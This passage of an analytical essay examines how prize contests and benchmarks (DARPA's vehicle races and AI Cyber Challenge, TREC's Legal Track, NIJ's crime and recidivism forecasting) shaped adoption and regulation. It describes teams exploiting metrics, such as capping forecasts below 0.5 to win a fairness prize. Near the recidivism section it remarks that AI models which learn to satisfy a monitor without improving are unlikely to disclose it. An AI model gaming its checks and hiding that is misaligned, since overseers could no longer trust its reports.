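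The same reasoning applies to the DMV's 50,000-mile minimum. A car that crashes once every 17,000 miles on average, a distance many people drive in a year or two, has about a 5% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. Meeting the mileage requirement is therefore also weak evidence by itself, which is a good reason for the department to require other evidence too. Measuring how often serious crashes happen takes far more driving. By June 2025 Waymo had logged 96 million miles with no human driver, and reported 79% fewer crashes that set off an airbag than its benchmark for human drivers, according to Buntz. The comparison is Waymo's own, but the company has driven enough miles to make one.

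A contest also happens once, whereas a regulator can change a permit as the product and its record change. According to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a manufacturer needs a modified permit, and usually more test miles, to make any of seven kinds of change, such as a new level of automation or different days of operation. If problems appear, the California DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or keep its cars off the road in bad weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

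The races showed that a machine could do the task at least once, under supervision. Before allowing the use, a regulator needs to know how often the machine fails, how badly, under what conditions, and who will step in when it does.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to the prize model in 2023 with a contest for software that finds and repairs security flaws in other software. It partnered with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health because hospitals are among the organisations that rely on vulnerable code. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final and received $2 million each (DARPA, 2024).

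The 2025 final used 24 real open-source projects, in which organisers planted 63 flaws. Each team's system worked for about 143 hours without human help, on a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for access to large language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring in *SoK*, a systematic study of the contest. A system earned up to 2 points for proving that a flaw existed, up to 6 for a patch that fixed it without breaking the program, up to 1 for judging whether somebody else's warning was genuine, and up to 7 for correctly linking all its findings about one flaw. Slow submissions earned as little as half the points. Wrong submissions reduced the score, and the penalty rose more steeply as accuracy fell. A team that was right half the time lost 6% of its points on a challenge, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%.

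Together the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Each task cost about $152 on average. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won $4 million.

The winner's margin is a weaker measure of skill than it appears. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits, and 210.7 for Theori. But Zhang and colleagues, who include people from the winning team and the organisers, found that most of the lead came from the later stages, after both rivals' systems had stopped working. A single standard technique could find about half of the flaws, and a system that only applied such techniques reliably would have placed in the top three. Reliability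 also matters in practice, so rewarding it is not a defect, but a buyer comparing the scores would need to know that they measured reliability as well as skill.

More seriously, a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong, for example by hiding a crash without removing its cause. When Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler AI tools on the same flaws, 38% of one tool's apparently successful patches and 46% of the other's failed human review. The best contest systems did better, but even Team Atlanta got only about 84% of its patches right.

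The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Engineers eventually reproduced 27 candidates, according to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, an account from the non-profit fund that managed the reporting. Some did not count as security problems under the affected project's rules. Projects had fixed others before the reports arrived, probably because the teams had already sent them testing code that found the same bugs.

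As with face recognition, the contest accounts for only part of the improvement. The systems found 22 planted flaws that a standard bug-finding tool missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to language models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI built those models for other reasons, and the models improved during the contest.

### Design choices that helped people use the results

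By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects outside the contest, including Android, Linux and the SQLite and Redis databases, Cybersecurity Dive reported in May. Prize-winning systems can easily go unused after a contest, and several features of this one's design probably helped prevent that.

DARPA built the contest around software that people already use and the way its maintainers work. An earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, had used customised programs on a special operating system. In the new one, tasks arrived as they would in ordinary development, when a maintainer released a new version or accepted a change to the code. The scoring also suited maintainers, who are short of time and already receive many worthless reports. It gave more points for repairs than for discoveries and penalised false claims.

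DARPA also required finalists to release their systems as open source, under terms it set before the final. The Grand Challenge had published every team's technical paper, and sharing methods is central to TREC, but releasing working code goes further. The code alone was not enough to run many of the systems elsewhere, because they depended on the contest's own computing set-up. Team Atlanta therefore developed OSS-CRS, a framework that lets people run the systems elsewhere and cap their costs. The Open Source Security Foundation now hosts it.

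The work still took money and human labour after the final. DARPA and its partner set aside $1.4 million for work on real software, with up to $10,000 per project, and had awarded $830,000 by the time the scheme ended. Engineers reproduced the flaws from the final before reporting them to maintainers. Such human checking mattered, because in a manual review of 630 AI-generated patches, reported by the foundation that published Woeste's account, 20% to 40% were wrong despite passing all the automatic checks.

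Maintainers' acceptance of reported flaws is the best evidence of field performance. FuzzingBrain, one of the finalists' systems, later found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 and had fixed 36 by the time Woeste wrote. Nobody ran a similar contest without the open-source rule or the follow-up money, so we can't tell how much each contributed, but this record seems very unlikely had the winning code stayed private.

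Adoption has been much slower among the operators of critical infrastructure, whom the contest was meant to protect. Theori had agreements with "fewer than five" of them by May 2026. Some operators did not see how the tools would fit their equipment, and some could not get permission to use them. Trail of Bits, working with the federal health department, had more success with medical devices, but it had to build an entirely new system. The contest's generous budgets may have added to the difficulty, since a small team of developers needs something that runs cheaply on one machine.

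### Whether any contest limited a use

These contests raised capability and, to different degrees, sped up adoption, but none restricted what anyone could do with the technology afterwards. TerraMax, a heavy truck, finished the 2005 race, but California prohibited autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more until April 2026, when the DMV lifted the ban and began requiring a million test miles before driverless commercial use.

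The AI Cyber Challenge's open-source requirement helped adoption more than any other rule, but it also made limits harder to impose. A licence that meets the Open Source Initiative's definition cannot forbid particular uses, so DARPA could not release the systems on those terms and reserve them for defenders. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that such tools also give attackers a potential advantage. DARPA is betting that defenders will gain more, and the fixes so far provide some support for that. Anthropic made the opposite choice in 2026, when it judged its own bug-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for public release.

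The contests came closest to setting a limit in their scoring. Teams in 2007 earned points for obeying traffic rules, and teams in 2025 lost points for wrong patches, so both had a reason to build more careful systems. That incentive ended with the prize, and stopping a company from later selling a less careful car or bug-finder would have required another rule.

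## How TREC changed search engines and document review in court

TREC, NIST's yearly evaluation of search systems, offers no prize money and bars participants from advertising their results. It has still influenced what American courts allow. In 2012 a judge cited a study of TREC data when he let a company use software to pick out the emails it had to hand over in a lawsuit.

### Pools, precision and recall

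Before TREC, the largest collection researchers commonly used to test search systems held about 12,000 documents. The first TREC supplied about 750,000, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), which NIST commissioned from the research institute RTI.

Each team returns a ranked list of documents for each of the shared queries. Nobody can read 750,000 documents per query, so the organisers take the top of each list, often the first 100 documents, and merge them into a pool. Human assessors judge only the pool, and everything outside it counts as irrelevant. The organisers can then calculate two scores:

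- Precision = relevant documents retrieved ÷ all documents retrieved
- Recall = relevant documents retrieved ÷ all relevant documents in the collection

Recall is one minus the miss rate. Precision corresponds to the share of watch-list alerts that point to the right person.

Suppose two teams search 1,000 documents and the organisers pool the top 10 from each. Five documents are on both lists, so the assessors read 15. They find 8 relevant documents, 6 of which Team A retrieved. Team A's precision is 6/10, or 60%, and its recall is 6/8, or 75%. But if 4 more relevant documents use unusual wording and neither team ranked them in its top 10, Team A's true recall is 6/12, or 50%.

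Team A still beats Team B, so pooling can rank the teams correctly even when it overstates their recall. It is less fair to a later system that finds the 4 missing documents, because the answer key marks them as irrelevant.

Oard and Webber (2013) point out in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* that lawyers need to know how many relevant documents they have missed. TREC's legal exercises therefore also sampled documents outside the pool. In 2010 assessors judged fewer than one in 1,000 of the documents that no team had ranked in its top 10,000, so each relevant document they found there counted as about 1,100 in the estimates. These estimates were rough. For one query, the 95% confidence interval for the number of relevant documents ran from 479 to 4,608, according to Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2010) in *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track*.

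### Measuring TREC's effect on search engines

Rowe and colleagues tried to value TREC by asking search researchers what its data, methods and workshops were worth to them. They received 404 responses, 93 of them from the United States. They counted $105 million in benefits to the American respondents' organisations, or $153 million after scaling up to organisations that had not responded. TREC's costs from 1991 to 2009 were about $30 million. Discounting costs and benefits at 7% a year gives a return of $3.35 to $5.07 per dollar.

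This return covers only benefits to researchers. To estimate the benefit to the public, Rowe and colleagues asked respondents how much web search had improved. On average, respondents thought that people in 2009 could find what they wanted in roughly half the time it took in 1999, and they credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. From these answers, Rowe and colleagues calculated that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching.

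The estimate of the return is the more believable of the two, since researchers have some idea of what it would cost to build a test collection. The 32% is an average of respondents' opinions about how much of an improvement was due to TREC, and they had estimated the improvement too. Nearly all of them had used TREC's data and about five in six had attended its workshops, so they knew the programme well but may have been inclined to think highly of it. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told the researchers that TREC had revitalised the field, but that it had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s because its collections had not kept up with those of the search companies. That period covers most of the decade in question. The survey is good evidence that specialists thought TREC mattered a lot, but I would not rely on the 32% figure.

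The evidence for the 1990s is firmer. One research group reran successive versions of search systems on the original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly by 1997. Keeping the test fixed avoids a problem with the early face recognition results, where the photographs changed from test to test. But the reruns do not show how fast the systems would have improved without TREC. *Information about Information* (Link, Rowe and Wood, 2011) found that research organisations that used TREC's output performed better than others, but better organisations may be more likely to use it.

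### Software against human reviewers

In an American civil lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that the other properly requests. The law requires a reasonable search at a proportionate cost, not a perfect one. Traditionally, junior lawyers read everything, but reviewers at TREC got through only about 20 to 25 documents an hour. At 20 an hour, 75 lawyers would need a year to read three million emails.

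TREC added a Legal Track in 2006 to test alternatives. The 2009 exercise used 569,034 emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and an invented fraud suit with seven requests for documents. One request was about the destruction of documents and another was about football, including gambling on it. Eleven teams took part and could use any mix of software and people. For each request, a senior lawyer called the "Topic Authority" decided which documents were relevant, and teams could question this lawyer for up to ten hours.

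Law students and professional reviewers then judged a sample of the emails. Teams could appeal these judgments, and the Topic Authority's ruling was final (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009, *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*).

Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, saw that the first judgments could also be used to measure how well people review documents. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), they scored the reviewers against the final rulings, as TREC had scored the teams, and compared the reviewers with two teams that had combined software with human judgment. H5, a commercial firm, wrote many very narrow search queries and refined them by checking samples. The University of Waterloo adapted a spam filter. People judged some documents, the software learned from those judgments and scored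 the rest, and people read the highest-scoring documents and corrected the software.

| Request | Software-assisted: recall / precision | Human reviewers: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% / 91.2% | 75.6% / 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 67.3% / 88.4% | 79.9% / 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% / 69.2% | 25.2% / 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% / 84.4% | 36.9% / 25.5% |
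| Football | 76.1% / 90.7% | 79.0% / 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% / 84.7% | 59.3% / 31.7% |

The difference in average precision was highly significant, but the difference in average recall was not. Most of the recall gap came from two requests, and on the other three the human reviewers did about as well or somewhat better. The strongest result was the saving in labour. People on the two teams read, on average, only 1.9% of the documents.

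The rarity of relevant emails explains much of the low precision of 5%, as with the watch-list alerts. Only about 1,500 of the 569,034 emails concerned prepaid deals, so wrongly marking 4% of the rest produces about 22,000 false positives.

Many of the misses were also simple mistakes. For two of the requests, Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that reviewers had rejected. They classed 65% of the rejections as clear errors, such as rejecting an email that asked a colleague to pay $80 for fantasy football, and 4% as debatable.

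### Objections to the comparison

The answer key depended on which decisions the teams chose to appeal. On the prepaid deals, Waterloo appealed 473 of its 497 disagreements with the reviewers and won 462. Each successful appeal raised Waterloo's score and lowered the reviewers'. Grossman and Cormack reply that errors nobody appealed stayed in the key as correct answers, which raised the reviewers' scores. This is reasonable, and a success rate of 98% suggests that the reviewers made many real mistakes, though the Topic Authority read the team's written case before ruling.

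Researchers also disagree about whether relevance has a right answer. In an earlier TREC study by Ellen Voorhees of NIST, two assessors agreed on fewer than half of the documents that at least one of them had marked relevant. Grossman and Cormack attributed most such inconsistency to human error. William Webber and two colleagues concluded that the judgments are inherently fuzzy, according to e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012). If Webber's group is right, part of the gap may reflect how well each side understood one lawyer's preferences. But a real law firm also has to follow its senior lawyer's view of the case, so this weakens the result less than it would in a test of general search.

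Five requests and one collection of emails are limited evidence. The Enron emails were also well known, a criticism the law firm Olshan noted in 2012. Grossman and Cormack acknowledged that prior knowledge of the case could have affected both the teams and the Topic Authorities.

They also picked the two teams out of eleven that seemed most likely to beat human review. To allow for this, they multiplied their significance values by eleven, and the significant differences remained significant. This addresses the possibility that the two teams were lucky, but it doesn't make them typical. On the topic of document destruction, the other two teams found 20% and 31% of the relevant emails, fewer than the human reviewers did, and with lower precision. The evidence supports the "can be" in the article's title, but it doesn't assure a lawyer that a different product will beat human review.

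The authors were also involved in the contest. Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry, which Cormack and Mojdeh (2009) describe in *Machine Learning for Information Retrieval*, and Grossman was the Topic Authority for H5's request. In each of the five comparisons, therefore, one of them was a contestant or the final judge. The article mentions their roles in running the track, and other researchers could ask NIST for the data, but the authors' involvement is still a serious reason to want independent confirmation.

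Some of the evidence came from a study by Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot, who used documents from a Justice Department review of a merger between Verizon and MCI. Measured against the original review, two computer systems had recall of 46% and 53%, about the same as two new teams of human reviewers (49% and 53%), and somewhat higher precision (27% and 30%, against 20% and 18%). The original review was imperfect, so the absolute figures mean little. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the better software-assisted methods were at least as accurate as ordinary human review and far cheaper, but weaker evidence that they find more of the relevant documents.

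### How the courts responded

In October 2011 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote in a legal magazine that many lawyers seemed to be waiting for a court to approve this kind of software. Four months later he approved it himself in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). Five women had sued an advertising group for sex discrimination, and the case involved about three million emails. The defendant put the cost of review at $5 per document, or about $15 million for all of them.

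Peck called the superiority of human review a myth, citing both studies and quoting Grossman and Cormack's conclusion. His other reasons were the parties' agreement to use the software, the number of emails, the cost, and the openness of the proposed process. The parties still disagreed about the details, and the plaintiffs argued that the method had to satisfy the legal test for scientific evidence. Peck held that this test governs expert evidence at trial, not how a party searches its files. The TREC findings therefore entered case law without the scrutiny that a court would give an expert witness.

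Instead, he relied on checks within the case. The defendant's senior lawyers would train the software on a random sample of 2,399 emails and other selected documents, then correct it over seven rounds of at least 500 documents each. Finally, they would read another random sample of 2,399 from the emails the software had marked as irrelevant. The plaintiffs would see everything the lawyers had read, apart from privileged material such as legal advice. Peck refused to let the defendant limit its review and production in advance to the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, and said he could order more rounds if the software was still unreliable.

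Peck set no pass mark for the final sample, which the plaintiffs saw as a flaw. If 24 of the 2,399 rejected emails in the sample turned out to be relevant, that would be only 1%, but 1% of nearly three million is about 30,000 missed emails. If the software had found 40,000 relevant ones, its recall would be just 57%. Peck wanted to see the actual numbers, and whether any missed email was important, before deciding how much more searching was worth the cost.

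A district judge adopted the decision that April, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap. In 2014 the US Tax Court rejected the tax authority's argument that the technology was unproven. In March 2015, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A*, Peck listed eight other cases in which courts had approved its use. He called it "black letter law", meaning settled law, that courts would permit a party to use the method on its own documents. He added that courts should not hold the method to a higher standard than keyword searches or human review.

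Judges denied some requests. A Nevada judge refused to let an insurer switch to the software after it had agreed to a different method. Other courts declined to force the software on parties that had already spent more than $1 million on keyword searches. These rulings show that lawyers could use the method and that some did, but not that most abandoned older methods.

The people who produced the evidence also helped apply it. In July 2015, in another *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.* order, Peck appointed Grossman to resolve the parties' disputes about the software, at $850 an hour, and cited her work on the Legal Track among her qualifications. Neither side questioned her expertise. Still, the same small group had helped run the test, interpreted its results and advised on their use, which is a good reason to care about checks that do not depend on them.

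### Why the evaluation changed practice

The link from TREC to legal practice is unusually easy to trace. Grossman and Cormack published their analysis in 2011, Peck quoted it in 2012, and later courts cited his ruling. Lawyers would probably have turned to the software eventually to save money, and Peck already favoured it. But lawyers had been hesitating because no court had approved it, and the studies helped Peck answer the objection that people review documents better.

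Judges could compare the software with the people it would replace because TREC's data included the performance of both. NIST's vendor tests mostly compare algorithms with one another, so a police department can use them to choose the best product but not to find out whether it will make fewer mistakes than the department's existing methods. In the Legal Track, human reviewers found an average of 59% of the relevant documents, which gave judges a realistic standard. Without it, software that missed a quarter of the relevant documents might have seemed unacceptable.

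Judges could also act on the evidence by approving a search plan, rejecting it, or ordering a party to search again. The opposing side had a strong interest in finding mistakes, and in cases like Da Silva Moore it could inspect the documents used to train and check the software.

Each case could also have its own test, using its own documents. This mattered because even the developers often could not tell how well their systems had worked. According to Cormack and colleagues, a Greek university in the 2010 exercise estimated average recall at 86.5% for the top-ranked documents in one entry, when it was actually 29.9%. Another team estimated 8% when it had found 42.5%. A good result at TREC would therefore have been a poor reason to skip the final sample in a real lawsuit.

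All this was much easier because the dispute was about accuracy and cost. The law already required companies to search their emails and hand over the relevant ones, whether a lawyer or a program did the sorting. Employees might object to strangers reading their messages, but human review exposed more of their messages to more people than software did. Separate rules covered privileged documents, including a right to demand the return of any released by mistake.

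The errors were also easier to correct than a wrongful arrest. A party that suspects documents are missing can ask the judge to order another search, although it may never learn of some omissions. Including an irrelevant email by mistake mostly wastes a lawyer's time.

No rule prohibited the software, so TREC did not have to take the place of a ban. It helped lawyers overcome their caution, while court orders continued to set the conditions of use.

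## Government contests to predict crime and reoffending

Unlike TREC, the National Institute of Justice (NIJ) has run contests for two uses that many people oppose altogether: forecasting where crime will occur so that police can patrol there, and forecasting which parolees the police will arrest again. NIJ measured accuracy in both contests and tried to measure racial fairness in the second.

### Forecasting crime in Portland

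NIJ launched the Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge in September 2016, with up to $1.2 million in prizes. Many police departments already used forecasting software, but nobody had comprehensively compared the products on sale, according to the launch announcement from the Office of Justice Programs (2016), NIJ's parent agency within the Justice Department. The contest would compare these "off-the-shelf" products with methods from other sciences.

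The police bureau in Portland, Oregon, supplied five years of records of calls for police help. Contestants used them to forecast where calls would concentrate in four categories (burglary, vehicle theft, street crime and all calls together). The forecasts covered five periods, ranging from a week to three months, that all began on 1 March 2017. Entries were due the day before. Nobody could leak the answers, because the events had not yet happened. This is a stronger safeguard than NIST's sequestered photographs. To get the latest information, one team collected part of the final day's calls from the police bureau's Twitter posts.

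Each contestant divided the city into cells of equal size and marked some of them as hotspots. Under the National Institute of Justice's rules, the hotspots had to cover between 0.25 and 0.75 square miles of a city of about 148 square miles. NIJ awarded separate prizes for two scores:

- Prediction Accuracy Index (PAI) = (calls in the hotspots ÷ all calls) ÷ (area of the hotspots ÷ area of the city)
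- Prediction Efficiency Index (PEI) = calls in the hotspots ÷ the most calls that the same area of cells could have caught

The PAI is the number of calls per unit area in the hotspots divided by the number per unit area in the whole city. Two academics competing as a team, George Mohler and Michael Porter, had one of the best records on this score. They describe their entry in *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts* (2017). Their street crime hotspots covered 0.17% of the city and contained 1,253 of the 8,480 calls over three months, or 14.8%, for a PAI of 87.

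That result is impressive, but street crime calls are common and tend to come from the same places. The team's one-month burglary forecast had a PAI of 25, which sounds good, but only 4 of the 93 calls came from the predicted hotspots. One more would have raised the score to about 32. With numbers this small, luck could easily decide who won a prize. A department that patrolled only the hotspots would also have been elsewhere for the other 89 calls.

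### Designing the map to suit the score

The two scores favour different maps. Suppose a city covers 100 square miles and receives 1,000 calls (the figures are invented):

| Hotspot area | Calls caught | PAI | Most calls that area could have caught | PEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 square miles | 100 | 40 | 200 | 50% |
| 0.75 square miles | 210 | 28 | 350 | 60% |

The smaller map scores better on accuracy (PAI) and the larger one on efficiency (PEI). Contestants noticed this and chose which score to pursue. Mohler and Porter pursued the PAI and did not try to compete on the PEI. A rival team chose the PEI, "somewhat arbitrarily" according to *Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods* (Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues, 2018). In categories where marking more cells could be expected to raise the PEI, the team marked as much of the city as the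 rules allowed. Both teams won many prizes. Mohler and Porter point out that the conflict between the scores matters less in practice, because a department with a fixed number of patrols cannot choose how much area to cover.

Contestants could also choose the shape of their cells. The smallest permitted cell was 62,500 square feet, such as a square 250 feet on a side or a strip 125 feet by 500 feet. Mohler and Porter used the minimum area and searched by computer for the cell height, position and angle that gave the highest PAI on past data. The rectangles on their street crime map ran from north-east to south-west. Using an adjustable grid instead of a fixed one with the same kind of model raised the PAI from 78.8 to 85.0 for street crime and from 13.6 to 18.1 for burglary. Flaxman and colleagues also tuned the size, shape and rotation of their cells.

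The rules allowed this, and it may be a legitimate way to improve a forecast. Crime often clusters along particular stretches of street, and a narrow cell at the right angle may fit one better than a square does. But it takes about 112 minimum-sized cells to cover a quarter of a square mile. These may be scattered across the city, and the score doesn't include the time officers would spend driving between them.

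Hunt (2018), an NIJ scientist, described a related problem in *NIJ's Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge*. Forecasts with smaller cells tended to have higher PAIs, and Hunt suggested that the index might need an adjustment for cell size. Otherwise, a police department that switched to smaller cells could appear to have a more effective strategy when only the unit of measurement had changed.

### What calls to the police measure

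A more basic objection is that a call for service records that somebody asked for the police, not that a crime took place. People who distrust the police may not call when they are robbed, and others may call about a neighbour who has done nothing wrong. NIJ also defined its crime categories broadly. "Street crime" included disturbances and threats, and "theft of auto" included calls about recovered cars, which may mark where a thief left the car instead of where it was stolen. NIJ excluded calls about domestic violence, rape, kidnapping and stalking, so the contest did not test forecasts of some of the most serious crimes.

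Police activity can also affect the records. When software sends more officers to a neighbourhood, they discover incidents that nobody would have reported, and the new records then seem to confirm the forecast. *Challenge Accepted* (Jegede, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) describes this feedback loop in a critique of NIJ's later contest. The loop affects records of calls less than records of arrests, because calls usually come from the public, but a police presence may still change how readily people call. An accurate forecast of calls is a good basis for deciding how many officers to have on duty, but a much weaker one for treating the people in a hotspot as suspects.

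A 2017 conference paper, also titled *The Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge*, went further and argued that turning crime prediction into a game reinforces "policing as usual" and existing disparities. The contest could hardly have been used to test this objection, because every entrant had to predict where people would call the police and could not score points by showing that a neighbourhood needed something other than a patrol.

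NIJ tested 62 algorithms, which Hunt called the largest known comparison of its kind. Their scores varied widely, and none did well across all categories and periods. Hunt's account of the results names no commercial products, so buyers could not use it to compare them. Mohler gave PredPol, one of the best-known sellers of crime forecasting software, as an affiliation, but he and Porter entered a new method under the name PASDA, so their success was not evidence about the software PredPol's customers were using. The contest also did not measure whether patrolling the predicted hotspots would reduce crime.

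### Forecasting arrests of people on parole

NIJ's Recidivism Forecasting Challenge followed in 2021, with $723,000 in prizes. It used records of about 25,800 people whom Georgia had released on parole between 2013 and 2015. Contestants received the complete records of 18,028 people, including whether police had arrested them again. For each of the other 7,807, they forecast the probability of arrest for a new felony or misdemeanour in the first, second and third years after release.

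NIJ scored accuracy by mean squared error, also known as the Brier score. If the forecast probability of arrest is 0.7 and police arrest the person, the error is 0.3 and the squared error is 0.09. If there is no arrest, the squared error is 0.49. The score is the average squared error over everyone, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.5 for every person scores 0.25.

The winners did better than that, but so did very simple methods. White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022), in *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, compared the winning entries with simple forecasts based on the average arrest rates of people of the same sex, race and age group. For men in the first year, the best simple forecast had an error of 0.210 and the best entry 0.190, about 10% lower. Unlike TREC, which had compared software with human reviewers, NIJ did not compare the entries with parole officers' judgment or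 with the risk scores that Georgia already used.

A second set of prizes took racial fairness into account. NIJ counted a person as "high risk" if the forecast was 0.5 or more, and a false positive was a person at high risk whom police did not arrest. It chose this kind of error because a wrong label can lead to excessive supervision, which research has linked to worse outcomes. The score was:

Fairness score = (1 − mean squared error) × (1 − gap in false positive rates between Black and white people)

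The National Institute of Justice calculated each entry's score separately for men and women, and the highest score won. In the contest rules, it warned that its measures of accuracy and fairness might not be the best ones, but said a contest needed a metric that everyone could understand.

### Winning a fairness prize by calling nobody high risk

The score had a flaw. A contestant could take every forecast of 0.5 or more and reduce it to 0.4999. Nobody would then count as high risk, both groups would have a false positive rate of zero, and the gap would vanish. The following figures are illustrative:

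| Entry | Mean squared error | Gap in false positive rates | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.190 | 0.05 | 0.81 × 0.95 = 0.770 |
| Every forecast capped below 0.5 | 0.192 | 0 | 0.808 × 1 = 0.808 |

Capping reduces accuracy so little because few forecasts are above 0.5. Police arrested only about 30% of the people in the data during their first year. Capping also adds little error to the forecasts it changes. If someone truly has a 60% chance of arrest, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24, and a forecast of 0.4999 has an expected squared error of about 0.25. In the example, capping would improve the score whenever it removed a gap of more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

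In *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge*, Mohler and Porter (2021) compared capping the forecasts with more sophisticated ways of reducing the gap. They built models on half of the 18,028 complete records and scored them on the other half. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.793 without a cap and 0.808 with one, while methods designed to balance the false positive rates scored between 0.794 and 0.804. The cap did as well as or better than everything else they tried, but they acknowledged that it was "not useful in practice" because a parole department needs to know who is at high risk.

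Adding a forecast that uses no information about individuals makes the fairness score look even worse as a measure. Giving everyone the average probability of 0.298 produces an error of about 0.209 and no false positives, for a fairness score of 0.791. That is about the same as linear regression (0.793) and logistic regression (0.787).

Mohler and Porter had used the cap in the contest itself, for women in all three rounds and for men in the third, according to their report, *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Report for Team PASDA* (Porter and Mohler, 2022). So few women had forecasts above 0.5 that the false positive rates were erratic, and it was safer to have no forecasts above that level. The team placed first, third and second in the fairness category for women. The cap did not guarantee a prize, since the team never reached the top five for men, even in the round in which it capped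 their forecasts.

Another winning team, MCHawks, did the same. Wheeler, one of its two members, explained in a blog post, *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge*, that the team had "simply clipped probabilities to be below 0.5". He thought the fairness measure was badly designed and wished that teams could submit one forecast for accuracy and another for fairness. The team described its own solution as "trivial" in a later paper, *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model* (2022). Both teams were open about what they had done, and much of the public knowledge of the flaw comes from them. AI models that learn to satisfy a monitor without behaving better are unlikely to disclose it.

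The cap hid a racial gap without removing it. Mohler and Porter also tried a threshold of 0.3, close to the actual arrest rate. At that threshold, linear regression labelled 48.5% of Black people and 35.4% of white people as high risk among those whom police did not arrest again. Capping forecasts at 0.4999 would not have changed either figure, because every forecast above 0.3 would have stayed above 0.3. A parole department could therefore have taken an entry with a perfect fairness result, used it with a threshold of 0.3, and found a gap of 13 percentage points.

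NIJ could not have solved this just by lowering the threshold, because contestants could have lowered their cap too. In Mohler and Porter's test, capping forecasts just below a threshold of 0.3 still scored 0.798, as high as any other method at that threshold. Porter and Mohler suggested that they would not have used a cap if NIJ had penalised false negatives, but that depends on the form of the penalty. Penalising the racial gap in false negative rates would not have worked, because a model that labels nobody as high risk misses everyone who is later arrested, Black or white, and the gap is zero. A better rule might require each entry to label the same share of people as high risk, which would prevent contestants from labelling nobody.

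### The ACLU researchers' critique

Jegede and colleagues, who work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its New York affiliate, object to the fairness score and much else about the contest. The ACLU has long criticised risk assessment in criminal justice, but several of their technical points come from the contest's winners.

NIJ described the subject of its contest as recidivism, or a return to crime, but contestants had to predict arrests. An arrest does not establish that somebody committed a crime, and the contest counted an arrest for trespassing the same as one for a violent assault. Arrests also depend on whom police watch. Black people are about a third of Georgia's population and 64% of those arrested there. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, a model can predict arrests accurately and still exaggerate the danger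 that Black people pose. Even an ideal fairness score based on arrests would not detect this exaggeration, because it would treat arrests as an accurate record of who committed crimes.

The data also included each person's existing risk score and level of supervision. People under closer supervision have more contact with parole officers, who therefore have more chances to discover violations. A new model could learn that close supervision predicts arrest, which could lead the department to supervise the same people even more closely. This is a good reason not to use such a model to set supervision levels, but it would matter less if the department used the forecasts only to offer help with housing or jobs.

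The third problem was data leakage, in which the data used to make a forecast contains clues about the answer. From the second round, contestants had figures on each person's drug tests and employment. These covered the whole period of supervision, or the time until a new arrest, so they included events that happened after a real parole officer would have had to make the forecast. One winning team noted that a large number of drug tests could reveal that someone had stayed out of trouble for a long time. Porter and Mohler found that no one with a blank entry for employment had a new arrest, so they set the forecast to zero for all 274 such people in the evaluation data.

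A team from the software company SAS discouraged the use of "any submitted models in live environments" because it believed that every top model owed its performance to leaked information. That claim seems too strong for the first round, when the test data did not yet contain the drug and employment figures and the best entry for men still beat the simple forecasts by about 10%. For the later rounds, the warning is hard to dismiss. Jegede and colleagues found that 7 of the 26 winning papers questioned the reliability or practical value of the results.

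They also complain that NIJ gave no sign that it had consulted the people whose records it used, and that some winners knew little about parole. One team of engineers, which won $6,000, said it was unfamiliar with research on recidivism. NIJ had invited outsiders in the hope of finding new methods, and an outsider's model does no harm if it stays in a contest. But someone who understood how parole departments use risk scores might have told NIJ that a threshold of 0.5 made little sense.

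### NIJ's reading of the results

The National Institute of Justice was more positive in its summary of the contest. It said the results showed the value of open data and open competition, and that fairness seemed to improve with accuracy. The second conclusion does not follow. Some winning teams had small fairness gaps because they had capped their forecasts, which slightly reduces accuracy.

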